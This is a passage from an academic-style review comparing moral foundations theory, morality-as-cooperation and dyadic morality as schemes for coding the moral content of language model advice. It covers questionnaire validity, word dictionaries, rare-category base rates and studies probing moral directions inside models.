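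Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, reached a more favourable conclusion from data on 30 societies. Five factors fitted the answers in both Western and non-Western countries, although the loadings differed. The choice of items probably explains much of the conflict with Iurino and Saucier. Doğruyol and colleagues' data contain only relevance items, while the 20-item form mixes these with items that ask for agreement. Some people rate almost everything as relevant, so their answers to the relevance items are similar across foundations. A model of the mixed questionnaire that ignores this habit will fit badly even if the foundations are real.

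The better fit that Wormley and colleagues achieved by separating the two item types supports this explanation. Separating them also changed how strongly the foundations correlated with people's attitudes, thinking styles and moral decisions. Some published correlations therefore partly reflect how people respond to a type of question. Others have proposed dropping the relevance items, but Wormley and colleagues recommend keeping them and modelling the difference. Item type doesn't account for all of the poor fit, since a model that allowed for it reached a CFI of only 0.91 in the British sample in the table.

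Some items also touch on more than one foundation. When Chen and colleagues used their MoVa prompt to label the 30 MFQ items, it assigned two foundations to 4 of them. One of these items says that the number one principle for government lawmaking should be fair treatment for everyone. It scored 1.00 for fairness and 0.99 for authority, and Chen and colleagues suggest removing the mention of government. Overlap was more common in the questionnaire for morality-as-cooperation (12 of 42 items) and in one for Schwartz's values (17 of 40).

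Such overlap can inflate the correlation between two foundations, because the same answer reflects both. But the audit depends on a prompt that asks what an item "involves", and a mention of government may not make people think about respect for authority. The coding model also found the intended foundation for every item, but the MFQ has been online for years and the model may have seen it in training. An item with two themes is not a problem when coding text, because multi-label coding allows for it.

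### Three factors or seven

Researchers who derive the number of factors from the data have reached different answers. Harper and Rhodes gave the MFQ and nine extra items about liberty to 428 British voters recruited through Facebook, Twitter and Reddit (*Reanalysing the factor structure of the moral foundations questionnaire*, 2021). They settled on three factors, which they called traditionalism, compassion and liberty. Traditionalism covers much of loyalty, authority and sanctity, while compassion covers care and fairness. A second sample of 322 people broadly confirmed this structure.

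Harper and Rhodes settled on three factors partly by judgment. A standard test had suggested five, but one of these had only two items and another only three, and the researchers preferred a simpler questionnaire. Their results do not show that British voters have exactly three moral concerns.

Zakharin and Bates instead increased the number of foundations from five to seven. Using data from 2,271 people, they built a model that kept care and fairness whole but replaced the three binding foundations with five. Loyalty split into loyalty to clan and loyalty to country, and sanctity split into purity and sanctity. Authority narrowed to respect for hierarchy. The model also has broader factors for individualizing and binding concerns, for a general tendency to give high ratings, and for a left or right "tilt". It also fitted four other samples, with 9,225 people in all, including Americans,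 Australians and Chinese. This makes it less likely that a model with so many parts fitted the first sample by chance.

A finding of three broad moral concerns is compatible with a finding of seven narrow ones if the narrow ones are correlated. The number of categories then depends on how much detail a researcher wants, and neither finding justifies treating five as the natural number.

This is a smaller problem for coding by topic than it may seem. Factor analysis shows which concerns go together across people, not whether two topics differ. Height and weight also go together, but they are different quantities. Similarly, people who value loyalty may also tend to value authority, but a reader can still distinguish "he sold out his team" from "he disobeyed his manager".

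Inferring a model's values is riskier. If a model often advises users to stand by their relatives and a researcher reports that it "values loyalty", readers may expect it to value patriotism too. But Zakharin and Bates found that loyalty to family and loyalty to country are partly separate in people. The factor studies also don't show how concerns group in a language model. When researchers compare a model's MFQ scores with national averages to find the country it most resembles, they assume invariance both among the countries and between people and the model.

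### The revised questionnaire

Defenders of MFT can accept much of this criticism and blame the questionnaire instead of the theory. Five-factor models fit better than models with fewer factors in most samples, even when the absolute fit was poor. Harper and Rhodes also cite work by Brandt, He and Bender (2020) suggesting that the lack of invariance does not change conclusions about differences between liberals and conservatives.

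The main reply is the MFQ-2, a 36-item questionnaire in which Atari and colleagues split fairness in two, making six foundations. For all items, respondents rate how well a statement describes them or their opinions, which avoids the original questionnaire's mixture of item types. *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (Wild, Fobi and Möhring, 2025) cites the fit reported by Atari and colleagues, a CFI of 0.979 and an RMSEA of 0.024, which is far better than the original's.

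Other researchers have since tested the MFQ-2. Wild and colleagues cite a Turkish study that supported the six foundations, and newer work by Zakharin and Bates in which American and British answers supported the six but again divided loyalty, this time between one's group and one's nation. Wild and colleagues also reanalysed answers from 1,049 trainee teachers in Ghana, which supported the six foundations but only weakly supported the broader individualizing and binding groups.

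These results make the six foundations a better-supported set than the original five. But good fit shows only that people answer six groups of statements consistently. Test makers choose items partly because they group cleanly, so the result can't rule out a seventh concern not covered by the questionnaire. The samples from the 25 populations are also less diverse than they might seem. According to PsyPost (2024), Atari and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were educated enough to complete online surveys.

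The revision matters most for studies that add foundation scores into group totals. Wild and colleagues keep equality in the individualizing group, where fairness used to be, but place proportionality in the binding group. An answer such as "a hard worker deserves more pay" therefore moves to the binding group. Researchers who kept only the old fairness labels have to recode the answers to calculate the new totals.

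### Prediction, cause and heritability

MFT owes much of its popularity to its account of political differences. A meta-analysis by Kivikangas and colleagues (2021), summarised by Wild and colleagues, found that people who scored higher on care and fairness tended to be less conservative, while those who scored higher on the binding foundations tended to be more conservative. In other research cited by Zakharin and Bates, MFQ scores helped predict votes even after allowing for demographic differences. But Zakharin and Bates report that the meta-analysis's correlations with political orientation were close to zero in Black samples. Since the pattern doesn't hold in every group of people, it may not hold for a language model either.

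The newer foundations make political readings even harder. According to *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*, progressives put special weight on care and equality, while both sides value proportionality. A high count of "fairness" in a model's answers could therefore indicate a left-wing leaning or no leaning, depending on whether the answers appeal to equality or proportionality.

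Researchers also dispute whether moral foundations shape political views or result from them. Zakharin and Bates summarise studies by Smith and colleagues and by Hatemi and colleagues, which found that foundation scores were unstable over time and reflected political attitudes rather than causing them. Harper and Rhodes quote Hatemi and colleagues' conclusion that political orientation is more stable than moral foundations. Poor measurement may explain part of this instability. Harper and Rhodes list reliability coefficients of 0.24 to 0.58 for the loyalty scale in earlier work, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. Scores from such a scale will change between surveys even if people's concern for loyalty stays the same.

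Experiments give more direct evidence that politics can affect the answers. Ciuk added partisan cues to MFQ items and found that people's agreement depended on whether the cue matched their side. Voelkel and Brandt asked about loyalty to a labour union instead of the country, and liberals then endorsed loyalty at high rates. The usual link between loyalty and conservatism therefore depends partly on which group the question is about.

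The same problem arises with model outputs. If a model tells a worker not to cross a picket line because colleagues depend on each other, a coder should label the advice as loyalty. A researcher who then adds that label to a "binding" total and reads the total as conservative would misdescribe the advice. The loyalty label is still correct, but the evidence on causes weakens political inferences from a moral profile.

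Heritability has even less bearing on coding. Some researchers have looked for genetic effects because MFT holds that people are born prepared for certain moral reactions. They compare identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins' scores are more alike than fraternal twins' scores, genes probably explain some of the differences between people. Zakharin and Bates report that Smith and colleagues found no evidence of heritability for the MFQ foundations.

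This result is weaker evidence against MFT than it may appear, because heritability concerns differences between people. Having two legs is innate, for example, but genes explain little of the variation in the number of legs because nearly everyone is born with two. Noisy scales would also hide any genetic effect. A topic label such as "care" would be just as usable if people learned the concern entirely from their parents.

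### From moral concerns to moral words

Even if the foundations are real concerns, people may not express them all equally in writing. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites work from 2021 by Kennedy, Atari and colleagues, who describe moral concerns as "differentially observable" in language. If so, the same amount of moral language can indicate different amounts of concern, depending on the foundation. A simple count can be badly wrong, as with the loyalty words in the sermons discussed earlier.

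Suppose people who care strongly about purity use twice as many purity words as other people, while those who care strongly about authority use hardly any more authority words than others do. A low authority count would then be poor evidence that a writer cares little about authority. Researchers can check for this problem in people by comparing their writing with their questionnaire scores. The check is much weaker for a language model, because it is unclear whether the questionnaire measures anything stable in the model. The problem affects the claim that a model cares less about authority than about purity, but not a claim about how often its advice mentions authority.

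### Do a model's abstract and concrete answers agree?

The best-known test of this kind is now mainly of historical interest because it used two models from 2023. *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 on the MFQ and 68 of the vignettes. Each model completed both instruments in the same conversation 200 times, half of them with the questionnaire first. Removing invalid responses left 189 from GPT-4 and 158 from Claude. Gemini Pro and Llama 2 did not produce enough usable answers.

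Nunes and colleagues measured consistency within each instrument using Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when answers to items on the same scale rise and fall together. They then used the MFQ scores to predict the vignette ratings and measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in the ratings that the scores explain.

| | Alpha, MFQ | Alpha, vignettes | R², MFQ predicting vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
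| People | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.17 to 0.38 |
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.01 to 0.06 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.04 to 0.10 |

People's questionnaire score for each foundation predicted how they rated violations of that foundation, but the models' scores almost never predicted their ratings. This mismatch is the "moral hypocrisy" mentioned earlier. Claude's purity score was related to its ratings for every foundation, which looks more like a general tendency to choose high or low numbers than a concern for purity.

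However, the method can't distinguish hypocrisy from stable values. It treats each run of a model as a separate person. With people, the regression shows whether those who care more about fairness also judge cheating more harshly. But all 189 GPT-4 responses came from the same model, so they differ mainly because of random sampling and the order of the questions. If a model condemned unfairness equally in every run, both in principle and in practice, the regression would have no variation to explain, and the model would look no better than one whose principles and judgments conflict.

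A better test would compare many models to see whether those that rate loyalty as more important on the MFQ also judge disloyal acts more harshly. Song and colleagues' comparison of eight models, described earlier, came closer to testing ordinary behaviour and also found a gap between questionnaire answers and replies, though it used Schwartz's values. Both studies give reason not to infer a model's values from one instrument, but their findings don't affect whether a coder can tell which foundation a reply mentions.

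### Foundations inside language models

*Tracing Moral Foundations* looks for the foundations in the internal activity of 14 newer models, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Half are base models, which have only learned to predict text, and the other half are versions that developers trained further to follow instructions. The team expanded the vignettes to about 200 short scenes per foundation, plus a set of scenes that break social conventions without being immoral. As a model reads a scene, its activity at each layer is a long list of numbers. The team averaged these lists for one foundation and subtracted the average for contrasting scenes:

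direction for a foundation = average activity for its scenes − average activity for the contrasting scenes

They then tested the directions on Reddit comments that people had labelled. If the care direction captures something general, comments about care should lie further along it than comments without moral content. In all seven base models, all five directions separated the comments to some extent, so the models had picked up these distinctions from ordinary text, before any training in how to answer users. Later training strengthened some distinctions and weakened others. For example, the care direction became clearer in one Llama model, while all five directions became less clear in one Qwen model.

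The directions separate real comments only modestly, although the paper calls them "highly separable". The median AUC across the base models was 0.61 for authority, the clearest foundation, and 0.56 for loyalty, the least clear. The directions may be real, but with AUCs this low they would make poor classifiers. Even these figures are somewhat optimistic, because they come from the layer where each direction worked best.

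The team also added a direction to the models' internal activity while the models answered the MFQ-2. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose or fell roughly in proportion to the amount added or subtracted. The directions come from concrete violations, whereas the MFQ-2 asks about general opinions, so the two kinds of judgment seem to share some internal basis in these models. This bears on the question Nunes and colleagues raised, but it doesn't show that a model's ordinary answers to the two instruments agree.

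Adding the directions also shifted the models' answers to a question about political ideology, and binding foundations were linked to conservatism, as in earlier research on people. The researchers changed something about the foundation, which surveys of people don't do, and the political answer changed. But the models learned from text in which people already connect these ideas, so the experiment can't establish whether the foundations or the ideology comes first in people.

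The comparison between foundations is less favourable to MFT. The team measured the distance between each pair of foundations in units similar to standard deviations. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models, with distances of 0.06 to 0.27. In one Llama model they were 0.07 apart, compared with 0.82 for sanctity and authority. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, and sanctity was far from the other foundations in 12. These distances suggest three groups: care by itself, sanctity by itself, and fairness, loyalty and authority together. This grouping does not match MFT's division into individualizing and binding foundations, and the probe study described earlier also found no evidence for that division.

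The team suggests that training models to comply with instructions may have pushed fairness, loyalty and authority together. That can't be the whole explanation, because loyalty and authority were also close in the base models. The comments may also play a part, since people often discuss loyalty and authority in the same settings, such as families, workplaces and armies. The overlap is also consistent with Haidt and Joseph's first list, which placed loyalty among the virtues of hierarchy, and with the fact that Mformer misclassified some disloyal acts as disobedience. Researchers who use a language model for coding should therefore check its loyalty and authority labels especially carefully.

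*Tracing Moral Foundations* presents its results as support for several separate moral dimensions over theories that reduce morality to harm, but the results are better evidence that models can recognise the foundations as topics than that they hold five separate values. Scenes about cheating and scenes about defilement differ in vocabulary and subject, so a model could separate them even if a single principle lay behind all moral judgment. Some of the finer internal features that the team examined also look like topics. One that they labelled as authority responds to job titles such as "assistant professor", and one labelled as care responds to descriptions of low-calorie food.

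### The family-shop answer under revised categories

The table applies the revised structures to the advice about the brother and the till. It covers the reasons given in the advice and the reference to the father, which only the second human coder counted.

| Words in the answer | Original five | MFQ-2 | Zakharin and Bates | Harper and Rhodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is not humiliated" | Care | Care | Care | Compassion |
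| "unfair to the staff" | Fairness | Proportionality | Fairness | Compassion |
| "the whole family" | Fairness or loyalty | Equality or loyalty | Fairness or loyalty to clan | Compassion or traditionalism |
| "Tell your father" | Authority | Authority | Hierarchy | Traditionalism |

Each coder's labels are based on the same words in every column, so the answer can still be coded by topic, but the summary changes. The first human coder assigned care and fairness, which are both individualizing in the original scheme. With the MFQ-2 categories, the same coder would assign care and proportionality, and half of these labels are binding in Wild and colleagues' grouping. For the second coder, who also found loyalty and authority, the binding share would rise from two of four labels to three of four. A study could describe this advice as typically liberal under the older grouping or mixed under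 the newer one.

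## Coding by type of cooperation

MFT has no category for ownership, so the two human coders of the family-shop answer had to put "The money belongs to the whole family" under fairness or loyalty, which is partly why they disagreed about loyalty. Morality-as-cooperation (MAC), whose main author is Oliver Scott Curry of the University of Oxford, includes a category for ownership. Curry derives MAC's categories from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices.

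### Seven problems and their solutions

Many dealings between people are not zero-sum, because everyone involved can do better by cooperating. Curry argues that humans have always faced the same few problems of cooperation, that evolution and culture have produced instincts and rules that solve them, and that people call these solutions morality. If each problem needs its own solution, there should be several kinds of moral value. *Mapping morality with a compass* (Curry, Chesters and Van Lissa, 2019) lists seven and leaves room for more.

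| Value | Problem | What people praise | What people condemn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | How to help relatives, who share one's genes | Care for kin | Neglect, incest |
| Group | How to act together when nobody knows what the others will do | Loyalty, unity, following local customs | Betrayal |
| Reciprocity | How to stop free riders, who take benefits and give nothing back | Returning favours, trust, forgiveness | Cheating, ingratitude |
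| Heroism | How to settle a conflict without a costly fight: the stronger side displays its strength | Bravery, generosity | Cowardice, miserliness |
| Deference | The same conflict, seen from the weaker side, which gives way | Respect, obedience, humility | Disrespect, arrogance |
| Fairness | How to settle a conflict over something divisible | Equal or proportionate shares, compromise | Favouritism |
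| Property | How to settle a conflict over something that one side already holds | Respect for possession | Theft, trespass |

For family, a gene for helping spreads if r × b > c, where b is the benefit to the relative, c is the loss to the helper and r is their relatedness. Full siblings have an r of one half, so a gene for helping a brother spreads when he gains more than twice what the helper loses.

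The last four values in the table all deal with conflict. Suppose two evenly matched rivals want something worth 4 points, and the loser of a fight gets −10. If they fight, each can expect (4 − 10) / 2 = −3. If they divide the prize, each gets 2. If one gives way because the other looks stronger or had the prize first, that one gets 0 and the other gets 4, so both do better than they would by fighting.

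MFT puts reciprocity and fairness in one category, but in MAC they solve different problems. Curry's chapter *Morality as cooperation* (2016) has an everyday example of each. Repaying £10 to a rich friend who has forgotten the loan is reciprocity. Offering to share a £20 note that you find while walking with a friend is fairness, because you have to divide something neither of you earned.

### Sixty societies, coded by hand

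If the theory is right, people everywhere should approve of all seven kinds of behaviour. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested this in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* using 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies. Coders decided whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. They found 962 judgments, of which 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft as a sign that the thief feared no one.

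The near-perfect result is partly due to the method. Under the coding instructions, the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval. The theory also allows for exceptions, since people may condemn one form of cooperation when it damages a larger one, as when bank robbers are loyal to each other. Still, a society that despised people for helping relatives or repaying debts would have stood out, and the coders found none. The study provides much less evidence that the list is complete, because the coders looked only for these seven behaviours.

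Curry and Mullins coded all the paragraphs themselves. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 they had marked as relevant. Agreement was good for property (a kappa of 0.75) but poor for fairness (0.14), even though the coders gave the same answer on fairness for 87 percent of the paragraphs. The third coder found fairness in 148 paragraphs where Curry and Mullins had not, mostly because those paragraphs contained general praise for sharing. Curry and colleagues counted sharing as fairness only if it settled or prevented a dispute. They acknowledge that the archive contained ample praise for sharing and generosity, but they often could not code it because it was unclear whether the recipients were relatives, group members or anyone at all. This problem matters for coding advice from language models, which may recommend kindness without mentioning any tie between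 the people involved.

### Two word lists

To extend the study, Alfano, Cheong and Curry built the Morality-as-Cooperation Dictionary (MAC-D) in *Moral universals* (2024). The three authors and five colleagues wrote down words and phrases for each value, such as "give-and-take" for reciprocity. They added related words from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and two of the authors removed the irrelevant ones. The dictionary has about 3,050 entries, with separate virtue and vice lists for each value. The lists range from 35 entries for the vices of fairness to 477 for the virtues of group loyalty.

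Because of this difference in length, users can compare scores for the same value across texts, but Alfano and colleagues warn against comparing scores for different values within a text. MAC-D could therefore show that one language model uses more family words than another, but not that a model gives more weight to family than to fairness.

The team applied MAC-D to 9,653 paragraphs about ethics from 256 societies, including the original 60. They used the hand-coded paragraphs to turn word counts into yes-or-no labels, and recorded a value as present in a society if the labels indicated it.

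| Value | Kappa, word list against hand coding | 60 societies, by hand | Same 60, by word list | Other 196, by word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 0.25 | 78% | 88% | 78% |
| Group | 0.10 | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Reciprocity | 0.21 | 72% | 88% | 69% |
| Heroism | 0.13 | 53% | 92% | 78% |
| Deference | 0.16 | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Fairness | 0.08 | 15% | 58% | 43% |
| Property | 0.23 | 90% | 85% | 76% |

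Each word list predicted its own value better than the other six lists did, so the lists pick up real differences. But for most of the values, they overestimate how many societies hold them. The figures for heroism are not directly comparable, because MAC-D includes generosity and the hand coding covered only bravery. Alfano and colleagues argue that the lists probably overestimate by a similar amount in the other 196 societies, so the true figures there should be close to those for the original 60.

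That inference is weak, because false detections add up across paragraphs. The list wrongly detected family in about 20 percent of the paragraphs that did not involve it. If such errors are independent, a society with ten paragraphs and no mention of family values has about a 90 percent chance of at least one false detection. The word counts also don't show whether a passage approves of the behaviour. One passage the team read says that the !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and have no ideal of brave masculinity. The team suggests that apparent counterexamples like this one reflect competition between values, but it is hard to see which value overrides bravery there.

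The extended dictionary, eMACD, takes its word scores from crowd annotations, as the eMFD does for MFT. *The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)* (Malik, Youk and colleagues, 2025) compares it with earlier dictionaries, including the eMFD, in ten analyses of material such as news, presidential speeches, social media and films. The eMACD did better in most of them. Curry, Alfano and Cheong are on the team, so the people who developed the theory and the first word list also helped to build and test the second. The team also includes Frederic Hopp, who led the work on the eMFD, which makes a bias against that dictionary less likely. But a dictionary can do better because of better annotation or a larger vocabulary, so these results are not direct evidence for the theory.

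### When a value is rare

Alfano and colleagues checked MAC-D against the 2,436 hand-coded paragraphs also used to test the MoVa prompt. On average, each value applies to only about 3 percent of the paragraphs, with family applying to 138 and fairness to seven.

MAC-D correctly classified 80 percent of the paragraphs as family or not family. A program that never assigned the family label would have been correct for 94 percent. MAC-D found 110 of the 138 family paragraphs, but it also applied the label to 469 others, so only 19 percent of its family labels were correct.

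With categories this rare, the choice of cut-off can decide the result. The table below applies invented error rates to real counts of true cases. The lenient cut-off finds 80 percent of the true cases and wrongly labels 20 percent of the other paragraphs, much as MAC-D did for family. The strict cut-off finds 40 percent of the true cases and wrongly labels 2 percent of the others.

| | Family | Fairness |
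|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs that involve the value | 138 (5.7%) | 7 (0.3%) |
| Labelled with the lenient cut-off | 570 (23%) | 491 (20%) |
| Labelled with the strict cut-off | 101 (4%) | 51 (2%) |

Family is really about 20 times as common as fairness, but it looks only twice as common with the strict cut-off and almost equally common with the lenient one. Only about three of the strict cut-off's 51 fairness labels are correct. When a value is this rare in a set of model answers, checking every labelled answer by hand makes more sense than relying on the percentage.

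The values may be less rare in advice than in ethnographies. Questions about shared flats, for example, would probably produce many answers about fairness. A cut-off chosen on the ethnographies would then be wrong in the other direction, so researchers need to choose a new one using a sample of the answers they are studying.

### The questionnaire

Curry and colleagues also tested whether the seven values are distinct in people's answers. Their questionnaire, the MAC-Q, copies the MFQ's division into relevance and agreement items, with three items of each type per value. They chose these 42 items from a pool of 154, partly for how well each correlated with other items for the same value. They found seven factors in the answers of 1,392 British adults, but they had used the same answers to choose the items, which made the test easy to pass.

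A more informative test used a fresh sample of 469 Americans, who completed both questionnaires. Their relevance answers again formed seven factors, one for each value, but their agreement answers formed only five, with the group items joining reciprocity and the heroism items joining deference. The seven-factor model also failed the CFI standard for the agreement items in both countries. The MFQ did worse. The Americans' relevance answers formed only two factors and their agreement answers four, and none of these matched a single foundation. But the test used the original MFQ, and the revised version has since fitted much better in other samples.

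Some results did not fit MAC. If morality is only about cooperation, people should not treat purity as a moral matter in itself. But the British sample that completed the MFQ rated purity about as relevant to right and wrong as loyalty to the group (3.80 and 3.77 on a six-point scale). For fairness and property, people's relevance scores were also only weakly related to their agreement scores. Someone who considers property relevant to right and wrong may not agree with the questionnaire's statements about it, so inferring a general attitude to property from a few labels in a model's answers is risky.

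### From foundations to types of cooperation

Fu and Rizoiu give a partial crosswalk to MFT, matching group loyalty with MFT's loyalty and deference with authority. They treat family, heroism and property as missing from MFT. A coder needs a fuller crosswalk, because MFT covers some of these topics under other names.

| Foundation | Closest types of cooperation | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Family, group or heroism, depending on who helps whom | Everyday kindness to a stranger often has no label |
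| Fairness | Fairness, reciprocity, property | Dividing, repaying and owning become separate |
| Loyalty | Family, group | Kin become separate from friends, teams and nations |
| Authority | Deference; group for local customs | Obedience becomes separate from tradition |
| Sanctity | None | Incest goes to family; other cases depend on who is affected |
| Liberty | None | Freedom from control has no label |

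MAC adds the most detail to what MFT calls fairness. Under MFT, "he stole her bike", "he never paid her back" and "he took the bigger half" can all be fairness, whereas MAC assigns them to property, reciprocity and fairness respectively. But MAC also merges some things that MFT now separates. The codebook for the 60-society study counts dividing something equally and dividing it by contribution as the same value, while the MFQ-2 has separate scales for equality and proportionality. In an experiment that the psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban cite against MAC, one player did three times as much work as the other. The player who did more work considered a proportional split fairer, and the other preferred an equal one. A MAC coder would label both views "fairness", so the coding would not show the disagreement.

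Heroism is only partly new in MAC. Curry and colleagues quote an earlier description of MFT that lists heroism among the virtues of loyalty, so MFT already covered a soldier's courage. MAC adds courage that does not serve a group, such as admitting a mistake that would be easy to hide.

Coders must also set aside the everyday meanings of some labels. MAC's family value concerns genetic relatives, and husband and wife are usually not related. Curry and colleagues therefore explain marriage mainly as a partnership, which belongs to the group value, and adultery as a broken agreement, which belongs to reciprocity. A language model may not make this distinction. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the prompted model labelled a passage about the faithfulness of married couples among the "Laplanders" as family, but the human coders did not. A prompt for MAC should therefore define each value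 instead of only naming it.

### The family-shop answer again

The same two coders now label the advice about the brother and the till, using the codebook from the 60-society study. As before, only the second coder goes beyond the stated reasons.

| Words in the answer | MFT label | MAC label | Who assigns the MAC label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "belongs to the whole family" | Fairness or loyalty | Property | Both |
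| "unfair to the staff" | Fairness | Fairness | Both |
| "is not humiliated" | Care | Family | Both |
| "Tell your father" | Authority | Deference | Second only |
| "own up" | None | Reciprocity | Second only |

Coders no longer disagree about loyalty, because taking shared money from a till clearly belongs in the property category. They still disagree about the father, but under a different label. They also now disagree about "own up", because the codebook counts making amends for cheating as reciprocity, but the answer does not say that the brother should pay anything back.

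Fairness is a less certain label here than under MFT. The answer objects that the staff are bearing a loss they did not cause, but nobody is dividing anything to settle a dispute, so a coder applying the strict rule from the 60-society study might leave the label out.

Under MAC, the concern about humiliation counts as family only because the thief is a brother. If he were an unrelated cashier and the answer used the same words, an MFT coder would still assign care. A MAC coder might assign the group value, because colleagues are on the same team, or no value at all.

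MAC-D would give a more lopsided result. "Unfair" is on its list for fairness, and "brother" was among its family words. If "father" and "family" are also family words, three of the four matches are for family, mostly because the answer has to mention the people involved. MAC-D omits "own" because of phrases such as "her own family", so "own up" doesn't count as property either.

None of these labels shows which value decided the matter. The philosopher David Wong, commenting on the 60-society study, recalls that Confucius thought a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi thought a son should follow what is right rather than his father. A model that advised the user to protect the brother, while admitting that the money was not his to take, could also get the labels "family" and "property". To distinguish that answer from this one, coders have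 to record which value the advice puts first.

### Harm, purity and care for strangers

The psychologist Paul Bloom objects that much of morality is not about cooperation. He argues that hitting someone without provocation is wrong everywhere, and that people's outrage at a man for having sex with a pig has little to do with his being a bad cooperator. Smith and Kurzban add the examples of food taboos, such as the Indian prohibition on killing cows, and the ban on selling kidneys, which prevents exchanges that would benefit both sides.

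Curry and colleagues reply that the moral status of harm depends on context. People condemn assault because it breaks the peace, but approve of punishment and self-defence, which protect cooperation. This is a reasonable argument against treating every injury as a violation, but it does not explain why cruelty to someone we have no dealings with seems wrong, and it gives coders no label for such cruelty.

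Curry and colleagues account for purity by arguing that people moralize disgust only when the behaviour affects others. In their example, avoiding rotten fruit is not a moral matter, but coughing in public without covering your mouth is. This works well for hygiene, but the explanations become very flexible when applied to taboos. Curry and colleagues suggest that Hindus may protect cows because they regard cows as family, as a symbol of the group, as deserving gratitude or as a sign of wealth. Each suggestion is possible, but together they cover four of the theory's seven values. If a model advises a user to respect the taboo, a coder cannot use the theory to decide which of the four to choose.

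Care for strangers raises a similar problem. MAC can treat a dangerous rescue as heroism, and generosity as a display of strength. But an output such as "Call an ambulance for him, he's in pain" is not praise for anyone's courage or status. In MAC's defence, care did not separate from fairness in the MFQ data that Curry and colleagues collected. The MFQ-2 results are evidence against MAC, because care and purity are separate factors in them. The 60-society study cannot settle the question, since it had no category for care and left much of the praise for generosity uncoded.

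Honesty and the freedom to run one's own life may well appear in a model's advice, and they are also hard to place. Curry and colleagues list honesty among the topics their theory has yet to explain, and their codebook has no entry for it. In reply to Wong, they treat the freedom to run one's own life as part of a fulfilling life but not necessarily of morality. "It's your decision" would therefore get no label under MAC, although it could count as liberty under MFT.

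The studies described here apply MAC almost entirely to text written by people. Fu and Rizoiu come closest to coding language model outputs, because they computed eMACD scores for 11,375 short moral rules based on chatbot replies. But they used the scores to help predict moral foundations, not to describe the chatbots' values. A researcher who wants to code advice with MAC should add categories for honesty, personal freedom, and care without a cooperative tie. Otherwise an answer based entirely on one of these would get seven zeros, the same code as text with no moral content.

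## Coding by perceived harm

MAC has no label for cruelty to a stranger. The theory of dyadic morality (TDM), developed by the psychologist Kurt Gray and several colleagues, treats that kind of act as the model for every wrong. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) proposed that people have a single mental template for immorality, an intentional agent paired with a suffering patient (the one acted upon). Coders using MFT or MAC identify which value a text appeals to, while those using TDM identify who harms whom.

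### An agent, a patient and damage

*The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Schein and Gray, 2018) defines harm as an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable patient. This is narrower than the everyday meaning because it excludes unintended damage, such as an earthquake destroying homes. It is also broader because the patient can be a soul, a group or the environment, as long as someone perceives it as vulnerable.

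All three parts are matters of degree. People strongly condemn a chief executive who hits a two-year-old in the face, because the agent, the patient and the cause of the pain are all obvious. They hardly condemn a one-year-old who squashes an ant. People also differ in how they perceive the parts. Schein and Gray describe two turkey farmers, one who sees caging birds as a matter of economics and one who sees the birds as animals with a rich mental life. On their theory, the farmers disagree about whether caging is wrong because they disagree about whether the birds are patients.

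An immoral act breaks a norm and provokes a bad feeling, but Schein and Gray argue that it must also be perceived as harmful. Someone who spits in their own soup before eating it breaks a norm and disgusts the other diners, but in their view the act lacks the force of a moral wrong because it doesn't seem to harm anyone.

Perceived harm in TDM is broader than the care foundation in MFT. Care is one of five concerns in MFT, so a betrayal can be wrong even if nobody suffers, whereas in TDM betrayal, cheating, disobedience and impurity are all wrong to the extent that people see them damaging someone. Schein and Gray compare the foundations to musical genres, which are useful for sorting songs but do not explain how people hear music. The table applies their idea to the vignettes used earlier to illustrate the foundations. The patients it lists are suggestions, since in TDM each perceiver identifies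 who is harmed.

| Violation | MFT label | Possible patients under TDM |
|---|---|---|
| A teenager chuckles at an amputee | Care | The amputee |
| A student copies a classmate's exam answers | Fairness | The classmate, other honest students |
| An employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year | Loyalty | Colleagues, the company |
| A girl takes the car after curfew | Authority | Her parents, other drivers, the girl herself |
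| A man has sex with a frozen chicken | Sanctity | His soul, people he might hurt later |

The patient is obvious in the first row and hard to identify in the last, where TDM predicts the most disagreement. A value can also be a patient. In a study by the anthropologist Richard Shweder, an Indian participant said that a widow who eats "hot" food will lose her sanctity and suffer as a result. Schein and Gray called such values intermediaries of harm, and acknowledged that nobody had yet tested this part of the theory.

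### Typecasting and missing victims

People judge minds on two dimensions: agency, the capacity to plan and act, and experience, the capacity to feel. Adults seem to have both, children and puppies mostly experience, and God and Google mostly agency. According to TDM, people find it hard to see someone as an agent and a patient at once, a tendency called moral typecasting. So they feel less sympathy for a villain in pain and blame a victim less for a later misdeed. Critics objected that the theory could not explain why some people blame victims of sexual assault. Schein and Gray reply that these people reverse the roles, treating the victim as the responsible agent and the attacker as the one who suffers.

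People also tend to fill in missing parts of the template, which Schein and Gray call dyadic completion. If they see suffering without a culprit, they look for an agent, and may blame a company or God for a disaster. If they see a bad person near a bad outcome, they infer a causal link. In one experiment, participants held a driver more responsible for a crash if he was rushing home to hide cocaine than if he was on an innocent errand. If they see a wrong without a victim, such as flag burning, they tend to perceive a victim.

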